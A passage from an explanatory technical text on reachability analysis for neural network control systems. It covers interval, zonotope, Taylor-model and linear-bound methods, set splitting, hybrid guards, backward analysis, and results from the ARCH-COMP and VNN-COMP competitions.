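Because reachability is undecidable, a sound program that always finishes must sometimes fail to recognise a safe system. Practical tools therefore compute over-approximations and sometimes return "unknown". Someone then has to find out whether the system fails the requirement or the approximation is too coarse. In Mountain Car, a single run from the edge of the failed slice showed that the controller itself fell short. If no such run is found, the usual remedy is to divide the starting set further, because smaller sets produce smaller errors. For the racing car, Ivanov and colleagues had to divide a starting range 20 cm wide by hand into 40 strips of 5 mm each to verify seven seconds of driving.

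## Computing every state the closed loop can reach

The racing car's starting range needed such narrow strips because errors in the computed sets grow as the analysis moves forward in time. Whatever kind of set it uses, a reachability tool for a neural network control system repeats the same few steps:

1. Take a set X that contains every state the plant may be in when the controller makes a decision.
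2. Compute bounds on the network's output over all of X.
3. Push X through the plant's differential equation for one control period, allowing every output within those bounds.
4. Check whether the result, including the states between the two decisions, touches an unsafe state.
5. Use the set at the end of the period as the new X, and repeat until the time horizon.

If X contains every real state at one decision, and neither computation leaves anything out, then the new X contains every real state at the next decision. The procedure is therefore sound for any number of periods. But it is useful only while the computed sets stay close to the true ones, which requires choosing the sets carefully.

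### A stable loop that seems to explode

Suppose the plant has a single variable x with the equation x′ = u, and the control period is 0.5 s. The controller is a network with two ReLU neurons, u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first term is −x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second is −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so the network always outputs −x. The output stays constant for each control period, so the next state is x + 0.5u = x − 0.5x = 0.5x. The state halves every period, so the loop is stable.

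Let x start anywhere in [0.8, 1.0]. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, records only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. The network's output lies in [−1.0, −0.8]. Adding half the output to x gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and an upper bound of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 after one period, while the true set is [0.4, 0.5].

| Control periods | True set | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
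| 0 | [0.8, 1.0] | [0.8, 1.0] |
| 1 | [0.4, 0.5] | [0.3, 0.6] |
| 2 | [0.2, 0.25] | [0, 0.45] |
| 3 | [0.1, 0.125] | [−0.225, 0.45] |
| 10 | [0.0008, 0.0010] | about [−5.8, 5.8] |

If the range of x has width w, so does the range of u, and adding half of u's range to x's range gives a width of 1.5w. After ten periods the computed interval is about 11.5 wide, while the true set has shrunk to a width of about 0.0002. If states beyond x = 2 are unsafe, the tool reports "unknown" even though the loop never comes near them.

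The error comes from treating x and u as independent, not from either half of the computation. The network's output range of [−1.0, −0.8] is exact, and the plant's equation is trivial. But the value 0.3 combines x = 0.8 with u = −1.0, which the network outputs only when x = 1.0. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, describes how such looseness compounds from step to step as a fundamental challenge of closed loops.

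Keeping the relation between u and x removes the error. On [0.8, 1.0] the network computes u = −x, so the next state is 0.5x, which lies in [0.4, 0.5], and each later step also halves the state. Real networks are not linear over the whole set, and neither are real plants, so practical tools keep an approximate relation and add a bound on its error. The tools differ mainly in the form of the relation and in how much computation it takes to propagate.

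### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a factor ranging from −1 to 1. The starting set above is x = 0.9 + 0.1β, where β is the factor. The network's output is then u = −0.9 − 0.1β, and the next state is x + 0.5u = 0.45 + 0.05β, which is exactly [0.4, 0.5]. The β terms partly cancel because x and u share the same β.

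With two variables the sets become more interesting. The braking car from the first section started 40 to 42 m from the lorry at 19 to 20 m/s, or d = 41 + β₁ and v = 19.5 + 0.5β₂. After half a second of braking,

d = 32.25 + β₁ − 0.25β₂ and v = 15.5 + 0.5β₂.

This parallelogram is the exact reachable set, without the impossible states in the corners of the rectangle.

For a linear plant, each step only multiplies each generator by a matrix, which takes little computation even with many variables. Zonotopes also rotate without error, whereas boxes accumulate an error called the wrapping effect. Suppose the dynamics turn a square by 45 degrees in each step, and the tool encloses the result in an upright box every time. Each box is √2 times as wide as the one before, so after eight steps the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide.

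Nonlinear functions take more computation because the tool replaces each one with a linear function plus an error term, and every error term needs its own generator. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) used networks with 200 tanh neurons in each layer, and every layer added about 200 generators. Tools therefore merge the least important generators into a few larger ones, which enlarges the set a little. In their experiments on classifiers, a limit of 128 generators reduced the share of the input area that the method could certify by at most 1.3 percentage points.

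A zonotope is also always convex and symmetric about its centre, but nonlinear dynamics can bend a set into a banana shape, which is neither. Polynomial zonotopes can represent such sets because they allow products of the factors. The points (β, β²), for example, form an arc of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can represent. If the plant's update consists only of sums and products, a polynomial zonotope can represent the next set exactly.

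The drawback is that the polynomials can grow very large. An update that squares a variable doubles the degree at each step, so ten steps can raise the degree from 1 to 1,024. The tool has to cut the polynomial back to a fixed degree and add an error term that bounds the removed terms.

### Taylor models and their limit on wide sets

The polynomial in each Taylor model that Flow* computes for Verisig is a function of the starting state and the time since the last decision. In the example loop, the polynomial is x(t) = (1 − t)x₀ for t between 0 and 0.5, and its error bound is zero. It describes every instant of the control period, so a safety check also covers the motion between decisions. For harder equations, Flow* has to truncate the polynomial and prove a bound on the remainder. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of terms. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 210 terms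 in six variables and 1,820 in twelve.

A Taylor polynomial matches a function's value and derivatives at one point, usually the middle of the set. It is very accurate near that point, but raising its degree can make it less accurate farther away. Xie and Alanwar show this for the sigmoid on the range from −4 to 4, where the sigmoid itself stays between 0 and 1.

| Degree | Largest error, Taylor | Largest error, Chebyshev |
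|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

This happens because the sigmoid's denominator, 1 + e^(−x), is zero at the complex number x = πi, a distance of π from the origin. The Taylor series around 0 converges only within that distance, and 4 is larger than π. For a steeper sigmoid s(x/τ) with a small τ, the limit shrinks to πτ. This limit is smallest when the set is centred on the steep part, where a controller switches from one behaviour to another.

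A Chebyshev polynomial instead passes through points spread over the whole range, more densely towards the ends. Xie and Alanwar prove that raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial cannot make the errors small on sets that reach beyond the limit. Chebyshev polynomials can give small errors on sets of any width, and the degree they need grows roughly in proportion to the width. Xie and Alanwar used these polynomials in polynomial zonotopes and left the rest of the computation unchanged, so that any difference in the results would come from the polynomials.

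In closed loops the difference was much smaller than the table suggests. On TORA, a standard benchmark in which a network controls a cart, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions both proved the published specification, and their sets agreed to eight digits. To separate them, Xie and Alanwar enlarged the starting set. With a sigmoid controller, the degree-4 Taylor version completed all ten control periods for starting sets up to 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version did so up to 102 times. With a tanh controller, the limits were 108 and 181 times. They also tested an oscillator whose damping depends on its position, with a starting set chosen to lie between the two versions' limits. The Taylor sets diverged at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev version proved that the oscillator stays in its safe range and reaches its goal.

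In early runs, the Chebyshev version's lead in closed loops was 33–38%, but it shrank to 9–22% when Xie and Alanwar improved the Taylor version's error bounds to make the comparison fair. Both versions enclose the error terms in a box after every step, and the wrapping effect then limits them equally. The Chebyshev version could handle one of the oscillator's starting sets in one piece, and the Taylor version could handle the same set once it was cut in two. The proofs cover a numerical integration formula for the plant, and they would need a further error term at each step to cover its continuous motion.

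### Linear bounds on the network

Another way to keep the relation between input and output is to bound the network's output from below and above with two linear functions of the state. CROWN is the best-known method of this kind, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply its current version to control problems.

The method starts from single neurons. If the input z of a ReLU neuron is surely positive or surely negative, the neuron is already linear. If z can range from l < 0 to h > 0, then

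αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l),

where the slope α may be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through its corner.

The computation then runs backwards through the network from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. For an upper bound, the method replaces each neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in the previous layer's neurons. The method repeats the replacement layer by layer until the expression depends only on the input. Because the expression stays symbolic until the end, terms from different neurons can cancel, which is not possible in interval arithmetic.

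The example loop shows how much depends on α. Let x lie anywhere in [−1, 1], so that both neurons may be on or off. The true next set is [−0.5, 0.5], and plain intervals give [−1.5, 1.5]. The upper bound on the network's output is

u ≤ −αx + (1 − x)/2,

and the lower bound mirrors it. With α = 0 the next set comes out as [−1, 1], with α = ½ as [−0.75, 0.75], and with α = 1 as [−0.5, 0.5], which is exact.

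Setting α = 0 gives the worst bounds for the closed loop, because the loop's behavior depends on how u varies with x, even though it gives the best bounds for the network alone. It places u in [−1, 1], the exact range, while α = 1 places it in [−2, 2]. CROWN's successors tune the slopes by gradient descent, so it helps to tune them for the quantity that the safety proof depends on.

These bounds take little computation. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much as computing a gradient, the basic operation of training, and graphics processors can run many passes at once. Their verifier also handles sines, products and other operations, so the plant's update can be part of the same computation. To cover several control periods, they bound one period, enclose the result in a box and start the next period from that box. Each box loses the relations between the variables,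 so the wrapping effect returns. The lines also fit less closely as the set grows.

### Splitting the starting set

Small sets give tight bounds. Cutting [−1, 1] at zero fixes which neuron is on in each half, so every method based on linear relations becomes exact. Cutting helps even plain intervals. In the loop that starts in [0.8, 1.0], cutting the starting set into 58 equal pieces reduces the computed width after ten periods from 11.5 to about 0.2.

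The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting the range of each of six variables into 58 pieces makes about 38 billion boxes. In a system with twelve variables, halving each range makes 4,096 boxes, and halving them all again makes almost 17 million. Faster hardware doesn't change this growth, so a tool has to choose its cuts carefully.

In a simulation-based strategy that Everett describes, the tool first runs the network on random inputs from the set and records the range of the outputs. It then computes sound bounds for each piece of the set. If a piece's bounds already lie within the recorded range, cutting it further could not shrink the overall result, so the tool cuts only the other pieces. Li and colleagues usually cut the variable with the largest product of width and coefficient in the linear bound, because it contributes most to the uncertainty.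 Their verifier processes tens of thousands of pieces at the same time.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al., September 2026) extends this approach to nonlinear closed loops with a method called CLIPPER. CLIPPER treats the plant's nonlinear functions as extra neurons in the network's computation and encloses them between linear bounds. Fifty control periods then become a single computation containing fifty copies of the network, and CLIPPER can propagate linear bounds backwards through all of it to the starting state.

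By default CLIPPER computes each step's box from the previous one, which is fast but loses the relations between variables and between steps. If a box is too loose to pass the safety check, CLIPPER recomputes that step's bounds in terms of the starting state. If they are still too loose, it splits the problem by cutting the range of a neuron's input or the range of a state variable at any step. In Akinwande and colleagues' tests on two benchmarks, with a limit of 96 pieces, allowing cuts at later steps made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25% longer.

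They tested CLIPPER on twelve problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for such tools. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold and computed reachable sets for the four problems whose specifications fail. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, solved eight of the twelve, and OvertPoly, the team's earlier solver, solved four. The table gives times in seconds for some of the problems.

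| Problem | Variables | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 60 | 12 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | no result | not supported |
| Unicycle (a simple car) | 4 | 79 | 13 | 3,941 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 106 | 7 | not supported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | no result | no result | not supported |

OvertPoly encodes the whole loop as a mixed-integer program, so comparing CLIPPER with it shows how much time fast bounds and well-chosen cuts can save. CORA is faster than CLIPPER on the car and navigation problems, probably because the sets rotate as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER stores its results as axis-aligned boxes, so it needs more cuts to offset the wrapping effect. All the tools in this comparison analyzed plants that advance in fixed steps, each adding the current rate of change times the step length. The proofs therefore hold for these simplified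 plants and not for the original differential equations.

### When a set straddles a guard

In a hybrid automaton, the set may contain states that belong to different modes. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, between 30 and 40 m from the lorry. Its controller uses the inequality from the first section, so the car accelerates if the distance is more than 39.3 m and brakes otherwise. The tool must cut the set at the guard and follow both parts. Half a second later, the car is 21 to 30.3 m away at 16 m/s if it braked, and 28.9 to 29.6 m away at 21.5 m/s if it accelerated. Both parts are safe, since the car needs 16 m to stop in the first case and 28.9 m in the second.

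The next decision may divide each part again, as happened with Verisig's quadrotor. Even with two possible actions, 20 decisions can produce more than a million sets.

Merging the parts again stops the growth but can make the proof fail. The smallest box around both parts of the car's set covers every distance from 21 to 30.3 m and every speed from 16 to 21.5 m/s. It therefore includes a state in which the car is 21 m from the lorry at 21.5 m/s and cannot stop in time. The car can never reach that state, but a tool that works with the merged box has to report "unknown". Tools therefore merge selectively, for example only sets that are in the same mode and close together.

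Some guards also become true during a control period. If the car is braking at 8 m/s² and its speed was between 1 and 2 m/s at the last decision, it stops between 0.125 and 0.25 s later. During that interval, some states are still in the mode "braking" and others have already jumped to "stopped". The tool has to collect all the states that can lie on the guard during the interval and start the new mode from this larger set, with the clock anywhere between 0.125 and 0.25 s. If the set representation does not keep the relation between the clock and the other variables, the tool treats every stopping position as possible at every one of these times.

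A hybrid zonotope can replace a list of sets. Some of its factors can take any value from −1 to 1, as in an ordinary zonotope, while others, called binary factors, can only be −1 or 1, so a single formula can describe many separate pieces. For instance, the car's two possible speeds are v = 18.75 + 2.75b with b = −1 or b = 1. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use hybrid zonotopes for loops in which both the plant and the controller are recurrent ReLU networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step. Every neuron that may be on or off adds one binary factor, and the resulting sets are exact.

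Each binary factor can double the number of pieces, and checking whether any piece is unsafe can require a long search. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit the number of binary factors. Their method ranks the undecided neurons by the area of the triangle between the ReLU's graph and its upper line, which is |l|h/2 for an input between l and h. It uses this ranking to choose which neurons to replace with the whole triangle, and it keeps the others exact. A higher limit makes the sets more accurate but the computation longer.

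### Working backwards

Bak and Tran found the failures of ACAS Xu by computing backwards from collisions. In a proof, backward analysis can leave less for forward analysis to cover. It needs one set for the states that reach the target under some disturbance and another for the states that reach it under every disturbance.

Suppose a disturbance e between −0.1 and 0.1 acts on the example loop, so that the next state is 0.5x + e, and the target is [−1, 1]. The next state is in the target for every possible disturbance if x is in [−1.8, 1.8], the "must" set, and for at least one disturbance if x is in [−2.2, 2.2], the "may" set. If the target is the goal, only the "must" set is useful for a proof. If the target is unsafe, a safety proof can cover only states outside the "may" set. An approximation of the "must" set may therefore be too small but never too large, and the reverse holds for the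 "may" set.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes both for nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers. For the "may" set, the program starts with the system's whole operating region. An optimiser finds the smallest and largest value of each variable from which one step can lead to the target, and these values define a smaller box. Bounds on the network and the plant are tighter over a smaller box, so repeating the calculation shrinks it again. The program stops after ten rounds or when the box hardly changes.

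For the "must" set, the most successful of their three methods samples points from that outer box and keeps those that are sure to lead into the goal. It then fits a large box inside the region these points span. Because the samples don't guarantee anything about the states between them, the program accepts the box only if a forward reachability computation confirms that every state in it ends up in the goal.

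FABRIC combines the two directions, running forward from the starting set for most of the time horizon and backward from the target for the last few steps. The system is guaranteed to reach its goal if the last forward set lies inside the "must" set. The system avoids the unsafe states if no forward set overlaps them and the last forward set overlaps none of the backward "may" sets. The table gives the times in seconds for the largest networks tested, which have twice as many neurons as the usual benchmark controllers.

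| Problem | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

A forward run can check both properties at once, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each. On the unicycle, FABRIC's two runs together are still almost four times as fast as the forward run, although only three of the 50 steps run backwards. On attitude control they take twice as long as the forward run, and on TORA nearly eight times as long. A backward step takes a lot of computation because it includes the forward problem, so the method saves time only where the forward sets have become hard to compute. Akinwande and colleagues chose the number of backward steps by hand for each problem and leave automating this choice to future work.

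### Why shorter control periods make the analysis harder

A controller that acts more often usually controls better because it uses more recent measurements. But more frequent decisions also mean that reachability analysis needs more steps to cover the same length of time, and each step adds error. In the example loop, with plain intervals, the width grows by a factor of 1 + T in every control period of T seconds. Over five seconds, it grows by a factor of 58 for T = 0.5, 117 for T = 0.1 and 145 for T = 0.01. The computation takes 10 steps for T = 0.5 and 500 for T = 0.01.

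The effect is much worse if every step adds an error that does not shrink with T. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) demonstrated this in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* with a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from simulated camera images, which a second network generates. They divided the range of positions and headings into 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, they computed which cells the aircraft could be in one control period later, and then searched this map for paths that leave the runway. The map can be used for any length of time, but it records only the aircraft's cell and not its exact position and heading within that cell, which adds an error at every step.

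At 100 decisions per second, the aircraft moves at most 5 cm between decisions, while a cell is more than 15 cm wide. An aircraft near the edge of its cell can still cross into the next one. The map then allows it to be anywhere in the new cell, including the far edge, from which it can cross again at the next decision. The aircraft can therefore drift sideways faster on the map than it can in reality. The table shows the share of cells from which ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found that the aircraft stays on the runway.

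| Decisions per second | Cells that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous control | 83–84% |

The last row comes from their new method, which applies to a controller that acts at every instant instead of holding its output. Such a loop has no control periods to step through, so the length of a step in the analysis no longer depends on how often the controller acts. For each cell, the method does the following:

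1. It simulates a number of runs from the cell and draws a region around them, with a margin.
2. It fits a linear formula to the network's output in that region, and adds an uncertainty range large enough to cover the differences it has observed.
3. It substitutes the formula and the uncertainty for the network in the plant's equations. The result is an ordinary differential equation with a disturbance, and CORA computes which cells the aircraft can reach in one step.
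4. If the computed set leaves the region at any moment, the method enlarges the region and starts again.

This is the same remedy as in the example loop, since the formula keeps the relation between the state and the command. But the result is sound only if the network's output stays within the uncertainty range everywhere in the region, not just at the sampled points. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to prove this with two open-loop verifiers, one of them alpha-beta-CROWN. For about 80% of the cells, the verifiers ran out of time or failed with an error, even with a limit as high as 12 hours for alpha-beta-CROWN. In most of the remaining cells the output stayed within the range, and in a few it exceeded the range by around 5%. The team responded by widening all the ranges by 10%, which lowered the share of passing cells from 84% to 83%, but most of the ranges remain unproved.

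## What current reachability tools can verify

Since 2019, developers of reachability tools for neural network control systems have tested them on a common set of problems each year in a category of the ARCH-COMP competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, from July 2026. Four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems on the same server, with a 64-core processor and almost a terabyte of memory. The organisers call the competition friendly and do not rank the tools. The teams choose their own settings for each problem, so the results show what a tool can do when its developers configure it.

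CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Flow*'s Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. immrax, from Georgia Tech, uses intervals and polytopes, and assumes the controller acts continuously rather than once per control period.

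A tool can return a proof, a violation or "unknown". To look for violations, the tools simulate runs from the starting set. If a run fails, CORA and JuliaReach compute a guaranteed enclosure of it, because numerical errors in the simulation could otherwise produce a false alarm.

### Four of the problems

| | Cruise control | Quadrotor | Spacecraft docking | Aircraft collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
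| Plant variables | 6 | 12 | 4 | 3, plus the last advisory |
| Controller | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 3 layers of 64 | 2 layers of 256 | 9 networks, each with 5 layers of 20 |
| Control period | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Time horizon | 5 s | 5 s | 40 s | 10 s |

In the cruise control problem, a car follows another on a straight road, starting 79 to 100 m behind at just over 30 m/s. The leader is travelling at 32 m/s when it receives a command to brake at 2 m/s². For five seconds the follower must keep a distance of at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel, which is about 52 m at its starting speed. All four tools prove that it does, and the slowest takes 3.2 seconds.

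The tools' proofs are correct, but a controller that never brakes would also meet the specification. Under the benchmark's equations, a follower that ignored the leader and held a steady 30.2 m/s would still be 67 m behind after five seconds, when the test ends, even from the smallest starting distance. It would first come too close after about 6.6 seconds and hit the leader after about ten.

The quadrotor problem is much harder. Its 12 variables are the drone's position, velocity, three angles and three rates of rotation. The drone starts level, with each coordinate of its position anywhere within 0.4 m of the origin and each component of its velocity between −0.4 and 0.4 m/s. It must climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 m and settle there within five seconds.

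CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 3,466 seconds, even though it processed the boxes in parallel. JuliaReach's reachable sets were too loose for a proof. It succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting ranges from ±0.4 to ±0.004, and the proof then took about ten seconds. The smaller starting set is a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions, so covering the original would take a trillion sets of that size.

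In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches a second, passive one. It starts 70 to 106 m away along each of two axes, moving at up to 0.28 m/s along each. Its speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre between the two spacecraft, so the limit falls as it gets closer. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit for the full 40 seconds, but no tool has proved it. CORA's reachable set grew extremely fast, and JuliaReach needed starting velocities half as large.

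The dynamics are linear and the network is modest, so Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The starting set also leaves almost no room for error. At its nearest corner, 99 m away, the speed limit is 0.403 m/s, and a spacecraft moving at 0.28 m/s along both axes has a speed of 0.396 m/s. A tool that overestimates the speed there by 2% cannot prove that the spacecraft stays within the limit.

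The collision avoidance problem uses VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 ft above an intruder, descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. Every second, a network issues one of nine advisories, and the pilot responds with an acceleration of at most a third of gravity. The two aircraft must be more than 100 ft apart vertically at each of the next ten steps.

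The specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the organisers let tools assume that the pilot always chooses either the middle of the allowed range or the worst case, the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. With the middle choice, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach prove the property for the two slower descents and find violations for the two faster ones. Only CORA and CROWN-Reach were run with the worst-case choice, and they prove the property only for the slowest descent. These proofs don't cover pilots who accelerate harder in one second than in the next, which could change the advisories that follow.

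The violations at 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s are not evidence against the networks, because no advice could have met the specification. An aircraft that starts 129 ft above the intruder at 25.5 ft/s and immediately pulls up as hard as the model allows is still only 99.5 ft above it after two seconds. The ten seconds also end 15 seconds before the aircraft would overlap horizontally, so neither verdict shows whether they would have collided.

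### Results on the other problems

The table gives the times in seconds for three of the tools. It omits immrax, which analysed a different model of the loop, and collision avoidance, where every run took less than half a second. A dash means the team published no result.

| Problem | Variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, staying in a box | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
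| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | violation, 5.6 | violation, 1.2 | violation, 0.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | violation, 6.8 | violation, 6.1 | violation, 1.9 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
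| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | smaller start only |
| Cart-pole | 4 | smaller start only, 227 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | smaller start only |

CORA solved the quadrotor in the competition but had no result on it in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues. The competition keeps the model's original differential equations, while that comparison used fixed time steps, and the settings probably differed too.

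The cart-pole problem has only four variables. The controller must balance a pole on a cart and, from eight to ten seconds, keep the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved this only after its developers shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in every dimension, which leaves less than 3% of its volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis must cover 500 decisions, ten times as many as for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because of this high frequency.

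Violations are usually quick to find, because one run that breaks the property is enough. On the airplane problem, JuliaReach starts from the highest value of every variable, and the plane leaves its permitted corridor within seven control periods. An engineer can replay such a run to look for the fault, which isn't possible when a tool returns "unknown". A property can still hold after an "unknown", but proving it can take much more work. For the double pendulum's first controller, CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds without an answer, while JuliaReach proved the property by splitting the starting set into 72 boxes and CROWN-Reach by splitting it into 225.

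The two navigation controllers do the same job but differ in their training. CORA verified the robust one about 180 times faster than the other.

### Switching between networks

VerticalCAS is the only one of the 12 problems in which the controller switches between several networks during a single run. Each of its nine networks corresponds to one previous advisory, so the current advisory determines which network runs next. This is a simple case of the mode switching that hybrid automata were invented to model, but neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports it directly, and their developers wrote special programs for this benchmark. CROWN-Reach bounds the network's nine outputs at each step and checks that only one advisory is possible. With a wider starting set, several advisories could be possible, and the analysis would branch.

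Switching had already caused the most trouble in the first edition. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, describe an earlier cart-pole problem whose network could only push the cart left or right with full force. Two of the three tools produced no result. The third, Verisig, verified the first half-second for part of the starting set. Its developers had split that part into 100 pieces, which took 16 minutes each on average. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues concluded that no feasible method existed for analysing hybrid systems together with neural network controllers.

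In the 2026 cart-pole, the force is instead proportional to the network's output, so the tools do not have to follow two branches at every decision. The problem is hard because there are many decisions and the tolerance is tight. The competition therefore provides good evidence about smooth plants with a sampled controller, but very little about plants or controllers that change mode.

### When the verdict depends on the model

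In the single pendulum problem, a ball on a rod starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright and may be moving away from upright at up to 0.2 radians per second. The controller updates its torque every 0.05 seconds and must keep the angle between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove that the controller does this.

The same controller fails with immrax, which assumes continuous control. A run that starts from the largest angle and the largest velocity is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 seconds. The same disagreement had appeared a year earlier, when immrax first took part, as *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) noted.

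Both verdicts are correct for their own models. Surprisingly, the controller that reacts at every instant does slightly worse than the one that waits 0.05 seconds between updates. The margin at the half-second mark is probably so thin that a small change in timing decides the outcome. Timing also varies on a real control computer, so a verdict with so little margin may not hold there. If a team changes the control period after the proof, it must redo the proof.

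JuliaReach's result on the unicycle also depends on treating the benchmark's small disturbance of the acceleration, at most 0.0001 in either direction, as a constant of unknown size. The proof therefore does not cover a disturbance that fluctuates during the drive.

### Progress since 2019

In 2019, three tools attempted five problems, each tool running on its developers' own computers. For the cruise control problem, Sherlock and Verisig each showed results for only one metre of the lead vehicle's 20-metre range of starting positions, and their developers noted that the rest could be done piece by piece. Sherlock took 329 seconds to solve the unicycle problem on an ordinary desktop processor. In 2026, three tools solved it with the same starting set and goal in 7 to 11 seconds, though some of this improvement must come from faster hardware.

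Since 2023 all tools have run on the same platform, which makes results easier to compare across years. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* records that returning tools ran up to ten times faster. Progress has since slowed. The 2026 edition reused all 12 problems from 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues found the lists of proofs, violations and unknowns essentially unchanged. The main improvement came from JuliaReach's developers, who rewrote some of its libraries and cut the time for TORA from 232 to 66 seconds and for the double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes.

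The controllers hardly grew between 2019 and 2026. In both years, none had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The airplane problem raised the maximum number of inputs from 5 to 12 and the maximum number of outputs from 2 to 6.

These figures describe the problems the organisers chose, so they do not prove that the tools would fail on larger ones. CROWN-Reach's developers write that its network analysis can scale to very large networks. But small problems such as docking and cart-pole are still open, so network size is not the only obstacle. Sasaki and colleagues kept the old problems because several remain unsolved, and they call for harder ones with larger networks and richer plants.

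### The gap to isolated networks

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers that analyse a network without a plant, uses far larger networks. The largest in 2025 was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). That is about 15,000 times as many parameters as the quadrotor's controller, which has roughly 9,000. The verifiers check whether the classifier's answer can change when one pixel, several pixels or all of them are altered slightly.

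The best tool in 2025 was alpha-beta-CROWN, which settled 2,575 main-track cases by proof or counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that it won again, settling 3,164 of 3,373 cases. The main track by then included VGGNet16, and alpha-beta-CROWN's score of 2,344 out of 2,400 points is so high that it must have settled at least some of the VGGNet16 cases.

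The size gap makes closed-loop tools look further behind than they are, because the two competitions pose different problems. A VNN-COMP case involves a single pass through the network, usually for a tiny set of inputs. In one benchmark, each pixel may change by 1/255 of its range, and in another, a camera moves by 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The quadrotor's analysis needs 50 passes, and the physics stretches and bends the set of possible states between passes.

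VNN-COMP's benchmarks also suggest that the plant accounts for the difference in network size. Two of them build a plant's dynamics into the network to check a stability or safety certificate. One of these networks has 275 parameters, and the others have between 1,000 and 4,000.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, of Stony Brook University, built Vibecheck, the second-placed tool in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Vibecheck settled 3,108 cases, 56 fewer than the winner. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for it, compared with one for alpha-beta-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, an established verifier (these counts include missing counterexamples). If AI can produce a competitive verifier this quickly, closed-loop tools may soon improve faster than they have since 2019.

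### What a solved benchmark means for a real vehicle

CORA's proof for the quadrotor covers every combination of starting position and velocity in the given ranges, at every instant of the five seconds. But the proof is about a set of equations, and a manufacturer would need several more things before it applied to a real drone.

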